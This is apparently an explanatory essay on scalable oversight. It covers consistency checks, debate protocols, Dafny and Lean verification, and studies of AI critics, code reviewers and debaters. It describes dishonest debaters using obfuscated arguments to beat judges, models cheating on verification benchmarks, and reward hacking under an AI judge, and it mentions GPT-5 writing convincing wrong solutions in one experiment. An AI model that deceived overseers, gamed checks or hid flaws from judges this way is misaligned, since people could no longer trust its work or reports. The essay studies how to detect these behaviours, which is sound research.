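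### When consistent wrong answers are rare

The best argument for these methods is that a strongly constrained problem should leave few ways for answers to be consistent but wrong. A properly made sudoku, for example, has only one solution, so anyone can confirm that a completed grid is right by checking it against the rules and the printed numbers.

The number of constraints matters a great deal. Suppose an answer consists of 20 yes-or-no claims, which can combine in about a million ways, and each constraint eliminates half of the remaining wrong combinations. Ten constraints leave about a thousand wrong answers that satisfy all of them. With thirty, there is about one chance in a thousand that any wrong answer survives.

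But tight constraints are not enough to find an error if they only relate the claims to each other. Without its printed numbers, a sudoku has about 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> valid solutions. If 100 people stand in a ring, each wearing one of two colours, and neighbours must wear different colours, only two arrangements work, and each is the opposite of the other. A model can therefore satisfy every rule and still be wrong about all 100 people. Knowing one person's colour would determine the rest. However, a search that starts from the wrong arrangement and changes one or two people at a time would have to break some rules before reaching the right one.

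Consistency is most informative when a few answers are known from outside the model and the model's mistakes are scattered. Qiu and colleagues found some encouraging evidence of this. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to hard maths problems, then used a tiny model to assess them. The tiny model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions to about five related problems helped predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. The experiment was preliminary, and GPT-5 was not trying to make its false solutions agree with each other.

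Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on groups of questions about pictures, which other researchers had designed so that a wrong answer would create a contradiction. For a picture of a brown horse, the questions might be "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" If a model answers "white" and "yes", one answer must be wrong, but "white" and "no" are consistent even though both are wrong. ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6 to 70.6 percent. Always picking the correct answer when it was among the model's top two would have raised it to 82.4 percent.

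Programs have many constraints that a computer can test, so scattered mistakes often cause crashes or mismatched data, but a shared misunderstanding may cause neither. If every function in a hotel's booking system handles the end date incorrectly in the same way, their results will be consistent with one another even though every bill is wrong.

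## Can the whole be written out and checked by machine?

If Alice writes down her whole argument, an opponent with as much time as she had can check all of it. Bob can't check an obfuscated argument this way in a recursive debate, because most of the argument is unwritten and he has to choose a branch before he sees the steps that might contain the flaw. In their 2024 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out every step before Bob objects.

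The earlier program change has 50 functions, each with a trace of 20 steps. Alice records the results of all 1,000 steps, and Bob works through the same steps and compares his results with hers. At the first step where their results differ, both started from the same values, so one of them got that step wrong. The judge can find out which by looking at that step alone. Under the recursive rules, Bob had one chance in 1,000 of picking the mistake if he didn't know where it was. Here he is sure to find it, with about as much effort as Alice spent.

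If every step has a definite answer, the honest debater always wins, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. This is true even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. A dishonest Alice has to write out her false step, and Bob will check it, while a dishonest Bob can only point to steps that are correct. The argument's fragility doesn't matter either, because Bob checks every step.

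### When people disagree about a step

Many steps don't have definite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where one step is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People will disagree about some studies, so Alice has to estimate how many would see a flaw. If she says 75 percent and Bob objects, the organizers ask real people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

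This version works only if small errors in such estimates have a small effect on the conclusion, a condition much like stability in prover-estimator debate. For example, if a survey asks a million people a yes-or-no question, changing a few answers barely affects the percentage who said yes, but changing just one affects whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is almost meaningless to ask for a result that sensitive.

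K is the largest factor by which an error in the individual judgements can grow by the time it reaches the conclusion. The number of human judgements needed grows as K² but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be enormous. Even when K is 1, the procedure in the proof needs about 20 million answers about the disputed step to estimate a percentage to within one part in 600. The proof requires far more certainty than most surveys do, but even the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 350,000 answers.

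Alice also has to be able to write her argument in steps that a patient person could check. For a program, this means documenting what each step of the code assumes and why its result follows. The programmer who submitted one giant Python function can't do this if they don't know why it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI systems may do useful work that can't be written out this way. They leave open whether a debate could handle that work without allowing obfuscated arguments again. They also point out that debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong, and writing everything down doesn't prevent this.

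They wrote out the proof of their main theorem to a stricter standard and had the proof checker Lean verify it. They tell readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version, which differ from those in the paper.

### What compilers and tests can see

A machine that can check every step doesn't need an opponent to show it where to look. Compilers already do this for types, which specify what kind of data each value is. They check every use of every value in a program, including in files that no reviewer has opened for years. If a programmer defines separate types for metres and feet, the compiler will reject any line that adds one to the other.

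Tests are less thorough but cover more kinds of fault. A test of the finished program runs the parts together, so it can expose a clash that nobody suspected. A tester who knows nothing about binary search can discover that *add* and *find* don't work together, but only by trying a number that puts the list out of order. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

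Program verifiers prove that code meets its specification for every input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, the programmer writes a specification, called a contract, beside each function. Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas, and a program called a solver tries to prove them.

### The sorted list with contracts

The programmer could give the two functions these contracts:

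- *add* requires a list in order. It guarantees that the list is still in order afterwards, and contains the new number as well as all the old ones.
- *find* requires a list in order. It guarantees to report that a number is there exactly when it is.

Dafny can now check each function without looking at the other's code. It rejects *add*, because putting 4 at the end of [2, 5, 9] breaks its guarantee to keep the list in order. It accepts *find*, because it works on every ordered list. Wherever the program calls *find*, Dafny also confirms that the list is in order, using only the guarantees of the functions that ran earlier. A program with 20 functions therefore needs 20 function checks and a short check at each call, instead of a comparison of all 190 pairs.

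Contracts can also deal with faults that involve more than two functions. In the earlier example, three functions could freeze a program because each locked one file and waited for a file that another had locked. Programmers often prevent this with a rule that every function locks files in a fixed order, such as customer, order, stock. The function that locks the stock file and then waits for the customer file breaks the rule, and a reviewer can see this without reading the other two functions.

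A verifier doesn't supply these rules, but it can lead a programmer to them if the programmer has written one strong guarantee. Suppose the only contract in the program is *find*'s guarantee to give the right answer. Dafny can't prove this for a list that may be out of order, so it rejects *find*, and the programmer adds the requirement that the list be in order. Dafny then rejects the places where the program calls *find* after *add*, because *add* has no contract guaranteeing order. Once the programmer adds that guarantee, Dafny rejects the code of *add*, which is where the bug is. If *find* had guaranteed only a yes or no answer, Dafny would have accepted the whole program at the start.

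### Can AI systems write the contracts?

Writing contracts that fit together takes skill, and early AI systems were very bad at it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, introduced a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. They chained together two to five functions from programming puzzles, so that each function's output became the next one's input. They confirmed that Dafny could verify each of the 300 resulting programs, then deleted the contracts and asked 13 models to write them again.

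With eight attempts per program, most models nearly always wrote contracts with valid syntax, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only 7 percent of the programs through the verifier. The 2026 version of the benchmark adds 100 programs whose functions are connected in more complicated ways. Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the best model on that version verified only 2 percent of the chains and most verified less than 1 percent. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models had passed more than 58 percent of the time.

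Xu and colleagues sorted 900 of the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A contract was wrong for the functions around it | 39.2% |
| The contracts or proof hints contradicted the code | 21.7% |
| The reasoning about a loop or recursion broke down | 14.1% |
| Other causes, such as syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% |

In one example of the most common failure, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative number, so the verifier rejected the program even though both functions were correct. In an example of the second kind, a model asserted in the middle of otherwise reasonable code that 0 is at least 1.

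Xu and colleagues conclude that these models lack an ability, and that giving them more attempts won't make up for it. Their comparison with single functions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DafnyBench, the main single-function benchmark, supplies the contracts and models only have to restore hints inside the functions. DafnyCOMP's programs also need about three and a half times as many hints.

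The models also wrote their contracts without seeing the verifier's error messages, which matter a great deal. When Xu and colleagues were building the benchmark, translating whole programs from Python into Dafny at once worked less than 5 percent of the time. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 translate the programs in small fragments, verify each one, and revise its work up to ten times in response to errors. This produced a verified program 47 percent of the time. The same model scored 3.3 percent on the finished benchmark with eight separate attempts.

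Scores on single functions have since risen substantially. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a retest of DafnyBench in which the best model verified about 89 percent of the programs, up from 68 percent in the original study. About 96 percent were verified by at least one model. *DafnyPro* (2026) reached 86 percent by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that did best on the first version of DafnyCOMP, a better system to work in. It also warns that some earlier scores were too high because models had cheated.

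These results are mostly about local repairs, so they don't show that newer models can write contracts for large programs. The models may also have seen the public benchmarks during training. The best evidence that AI systems can now make very many parts fit together comes from mathematics.

### A proof that almost nobody understood

A formal proof is built much like a verified program. Each lemma, or intermediate result, has a statement that acts as its contract. Later steps can use the statement regardless of how the lemma was proved, and Lean checks every proof against its statement.

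OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with such a formal version. The day after its release in October 2026, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the hundreds of proofs published with it had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked the model Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, and its answer combined claims from all over the paper.

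A person checking that paper a page at a time would be in much the same position as the reviewer who sees only *add*. One false step could also invalidate the whole argument. Lean can still certify it, because it checks every step and every use of every lemma, so nobody has to guess where a mistake might be. Ordinary papers don't get this check. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had been formalized, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

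Until recently, writing everything out took too much work to be practical for most arguments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

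A proof of that size contains a vast number of lemmas whose statements have to fit together exactly. The failures on DafnyCOMP therefore look more like a limit of 2025 models working without feedback than a lasting one. Software may still be harder in some ways, because programmers, unlike mathematicians, don't usually start with a precise statement of what they want to prove.

Even running the check can take a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

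### Mistakes in the checker

Checkers are programs, and they have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, had failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. After another user exploited the same bug in a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

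The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda inspected the part that Lean skipped but had a different bug, and the proof happened to exploit both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had copied that part of Lean's design. This is another case of correlated error. A second checker protects best against mistakes in the first if it is written separately. De Moura still recommends independent checkers, since getting the false proof past two of them took two distinct bugs, but says that users need current versions of both.

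Dafny users have to trust more software, because Dafny relies on a large verifier and a compiler as well as a solver. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2026) note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that nobody has proved the verifier or the compiler correct, and that people have found bugs in both that undermine their guarantees. They built versions of both with proofs of correctness, but only for part of the language.

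### Did it prove the right thing?

A more common problem is that a checker has correctly verified a different statement from the one people think it has. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will compile and the error may go unnoticed.

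Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it does. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one corollary.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can still be a lot. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of these contain definitions that determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement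 is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Here the tight constraints help, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A certificate for a theorem also doesn't certify the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is proved regardless of the written proof. But a supervisor who wants to learn from the written explanation why the theorem is true, or why a program works, still has to check that explanation.

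### What people want from a program

This problem is worse for programs, because there is often no agreed statement to compare the contract with. Suppose the contract for *add* requires only that the list be in order afterwards. A function that deletes every number in the list satisfies this contract, since an empty list is in order. The verifier will accept the function, but a test that adds a number and then looks for it will fail.

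One remedy is to test the contract as well as the code. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write stronger contracts with negative tests, which are examples of wrong behaviour that a good contract should rule out. For *add*, a negative test might start with [2, 5, 9], add 4, and end with an empty list. But somebody has to choose these examples, and a misunderstanding about what the user wanted will affect that choice too.

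A contract can also include a requirement that no input can meet. If a function requires a list that is both empty and contains the number 4, a verifier can prove any claim about what the function does with such a list, because no such list exists. The contradiction shows up when another part of the program calls the function. If nothing in the program calls it, because it is meant for other people's software, the verifier will report success.

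Some of what people want has no formal version. In the restaurant booking system, a verifier can prove that every cancelled table becomes available again, but not that the cancellation fee is fair to guests who fall ill. A programmer could write a rule that waives the fee for anyone with a doctor's note, and the verifier could prove that the program follows it. People would still have to decide whether the rule is fair, which may require knowing how it interacts with the restaurant's deposits, reminders and waiting list.

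## What have experiments found when AI debaters and critics are tested?

AI critics find many mistakes in code, and a good critic can help a weaker judge. But in most experiments the critic can point to the mistake in one place, so the results reveal little about faults that come from how distant parts fit together. No published experiment appears to vary how tightly claims depend on each other while keeping the rest of the task the same.

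### Faults in one place and faults across files

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write criticisms of computer code. On code with naturally occurring language-model mistakes, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those written by people 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

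When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said the work focused on errors that can be pointed out in one place and left mistakes spread across many parts of an answer for future work. We can therefore learn little from the results about clashes like the one between *add* and *find*, where each function looks fine by itself.

Among later tests of AI code review, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of coupling. Kumar collected 350 changes to open-source projects, with human reviewers' comments on them, and sorted the changes by whether the evidence of a problem lay in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in other files that depend on the changed one. None of eight models found more than 31 percent of the problems the reviewers had raised. The table gives the scores of three models that saw little more than the change itself. The scores combine the share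 of problems found with penalties for false or repetitive comments.

| Model | Changed lines | Same file | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Kumar describes the scores for problems in other files as near zero, but they aren't much lower than the rest, and they come from only 20 changes.

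The small gap isn't very reassuring either, because Kumar classified problems by where the human reviewer's comment was attached. A reviewer who noticed that *add* breaks *find* would probably comment on the new line in *add*, and the problem would count as visible in the changed lines. The models also had little chance to look at other files, because they received at most about 2,500 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and the average change in the collection added or removed 281 lines.

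Extra context made the reviews worse. When Kumar added material about the surrounding code, Sonnet's score for problems elsewhere in the same file fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Kumar thinks the models had trouble telling changed code from unchanged code. A reviewer that could open files as needed might do better, but these models were given only a fixed prompt.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each of which had introduced a bug that programmers later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Nineteen of the bugs concerned interfaces or the integration of different parts, and 144 concerned a program's logic. GPT-5.2 found 30 percent of the interface and integration bugs and 36 percent of the logic bugs, while GPT-5 mini found 37 percent and 34 percent. One bug out of 19 is about five percentage points, so neither difference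 means much.

Before the test, Pereira and colleagues also had a language model discard any bug that a reader couldn't infer from the code in question, to remove cases that need outside context. They kept only bugs that they could trace to a single earlier change. This filtering makes the scoring fairer, but it probably removed many of the most tightly coupled faults.

In their tests, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8 percent of the known bugs, although the AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team that judged it only by the quality of its individual comments would have missed how few bugs it found.

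The largest gap between simple and coupled faults comes from a test in which the reviewers couldn't see the rest of the program. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) gave two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, one Python function at a time. Both were right on about 60 percent of bugs that involved a missing check for an empty value. On a category that covers interactions between several components, Llama was right 22 percent of the time and Mistral 17 percent. We'd expect this gap if the prompt leaves out one of the conflicting pieces of code. The test doesn't show whether the models would find the fault if they could read the whole program, and the category may also contain other complicated bugs.

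Reviewers can also notice that something is wrong without knowing what. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty solutions to short programming exercises, it described the right symptom 98 percent of the time but identified the right kind of bug only 59 percent. A debater facing an obfuscated argument is in a similar position, although "this will give the wrong output" is an easy symptom to get right, and these exercises were short enough to read in full.

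A reviewer can also find a defect and still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave models from the Claude 5.5 family plausible but wrong patches to review. At its high effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. The researchers didn't determine why. One possibility is that a defect looks tolerable to a reviewer who doesn't know what else relies on the code.

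### Judges who can't see the evidence

In many early experiments on AI debate, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates between two copies of Claude 2 about stories that the judge, another version of Claude 2, hadn't read. Each debater argued for one of two answers, and software marked which of its quotations were genuine. After training, the judge was right 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for a trained judge that saw only the question and answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used reading comprehension questions, found that training the debaters made judges more accurate too.

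A debate like this helps mainly by giving the judge missing facts. One genuine quotation may settle a question about a story, but an accurate quotation from *add* doesn't settle whether the program works. Checking a few facts could even mislead the judge, since a dishonest debater can make many true but irrelevant claims, and a judge who confirms one may trust the conclusion too.

Debate has worked less well when the judge has the same material as the debaters. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on maths, coding and logic as well as reading, and found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed.

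### Judges who can see the whole answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found better results in some cases. In their version, one model solves a problem and a copy of that model decides whether to agree with the solution. The two then argue for two rounds. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

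The table gives the judges' scores when they saw only the solution, the solution and its author's defence, the solution and one critique, or a full debate. Each score averages the judge's F1 on correct and incorrect solutions, which penalizes a judge who accepts everything. If 60.8 percent of solutions were correct, such a judge would be right 60.8 percent of the time but score only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
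|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
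| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Full debate significantly beat the author's defence in five of the eight cases. In plain accuracy, these gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The defence was easy to beat on the maths problems, where every judge did worse with it than with the solution alone. Debate was clearly better than the solution alone in four cases.

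Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. The weaker judges tended to summarize the critic's argument instead of checking it, and they made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check, so their poor results are weak evidence about debate itself. Even a stronger judge relied heavily on the critic. In the coding debates between the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

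A competitive programming solution is tightly coupled, since one wrong line can make it fail, and a single wrong square makes a puzzle answer wrong. But both are short enough for the critic to read in full, and the critic can often prove an error with one example, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output, or an example grid that contradicts the rule proposed for a puzzle.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that a capable critic can help with a coupled problem when it can see the whole solution. They don't test recursive debate, where most of the argument stays unwritten. They also weren't designed to include flaws that the critic can't find, so they can't show what would happen with an obfuscated argument.

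### When two experts disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a more cooperative method they call disagreement resolution. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer.

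| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution discussion | 62.1% |

Because exactly one of the two models was right each time, choosing between them at random would score 50 percent. The debates therefore narrowed the choice to two answers but, on average, did not help these judges pick the correct one. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly better than disagreement resolution, although a real supervisor may not know which model is stronger.

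The cooperative method works mostly by leaving the judge little to decide. The two models agreed on nearly every question, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often that shared answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer.

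Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges but lost by about three points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from an argument between opponents. The questions required expert knowledge, but the experiment didn't measure how much the steps in each argument depended on one another.

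### How long can models argue?

Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that current models can't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns, because their accuracy decays and the argument falls apart. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He therefore thinks present experiments don't show how debate would work between superintelligent systems.

This matters for coupled problems because a recursive debate over 1,024 parts takes ten rounds. A debater with a 95 percent chance of answering accurately in each round would get through all ten without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. An honest debater might then lose because of its own mistake, which researchers could easily confuse with a weakness in the debate's rules.

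The results above are mostly consistent with Irving's remark. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the two rounds of rebuttals never raised a judge's score by more than 0.02, and in one case lowered it by 0.05. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better with separate arguments than with a debate in which the models replied to each other. Some of the models were also unstable during the cooperative discussions. Of the answer changes the researchers counted for GPT-4o, 36 percent were from right to wrong and 50 percent from wrong to right.

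But extra rounds may also have been useless because the first one left little to add, as when the critic's first statement includes an input that breaks the program. Neither experiment ran for more than five turns, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the evidence doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 could sustain a longer debate on a problem that needs one.

Rebuttals might also matter more in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test. Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and it may help there by making it harder for a model to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training on maths problems with an AI judge. When researchers trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced this problem.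 The researchers could measure real accuracy because the problems had known answers. However, neither this result nor Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate shows that debaters can find flaws in large programs.

### Would an experiment notice an obfuscated argument?

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Irving said that experiments since the original human debates had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too few experiments had studied the problem in detail.

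A small experiment could easily miss the effect of obfuscated arguments. Suppose judges reach the right verdict in 80 percent of ordinary debates, but one debate in twenty depends on an obfuscated argument, and they always get those wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 76 percent. With 120 debates, the number of puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the margin of error is about seven points either way, too large to reliably detect a four-point drop. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,700 debates that might include such arguments and another 1,700 that did not.

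Barnes replied that she would prefer experiments in which well-informed, well-trained human judges engage deeply with the debate. She would test whether they get the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She argued that researchers looking for a small improvement need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Shallow debates are presumably also the least likely to contain an argument too complicated for either side to understand.

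Her standard makes failures much easier to see. If judges were right in 99 percent of ordinary debates, 120 debates would normally produce about one mistake. Six obfuscated arguments would raise that to about seven, and researchers could read all seven transcripts to find out what happened. Irving agreed, and said this high standard distinguished her experiments from some of the later ones.

Researchers disagree more sharply over whether tests need a real adversary. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic may agree with the solution, and nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. They chose this because forcing an AI to defend a wrong answer makes the comparison with a single adviser unfair. Julian Michael, who has worked on several earlier debate experiments, objected that this is a more elaborate way of grading answers, not adversarial debate. He thinks research on scalable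 oversight needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to train models in both settings.

Experiments with a cooperative critic can show whether a second opinion helps a judge label answers correctly, but not whether a model trained to win would learn to write obfuscated arguments.

Reliable labels are also hard to obtain. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several collections of problems because the labels were often wrong, and others because the models already solved nearly every problem. Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to sort 60 review comments by whether they identified the known bug, made some other valid point, or were noise. Pairs of developers agreed on only 48 to 75 percent of the comments. A study that aims for 99 percent reliability can't use labels this inconsistent.

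Pfau's proposed "proof advice" problems, which are about textbook proofs, would avoid some of this difficulty because anyone with the book can look up the answer. He means them as a stand-in for research advice in general, where people often have to rely on taste. He expects models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser ones, so for him the practical question is how much it takes to make this transfer more reliable through debate.

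These problems could test whether honest debaters can find stable arguments when a question doesn't have a neat proof. They would be less suited to measuring the effect of coupling, because the judge can't see the proof, as in the debates about stories. A wrong verdict might therefore come from missing information rather than from how the claims fit together.
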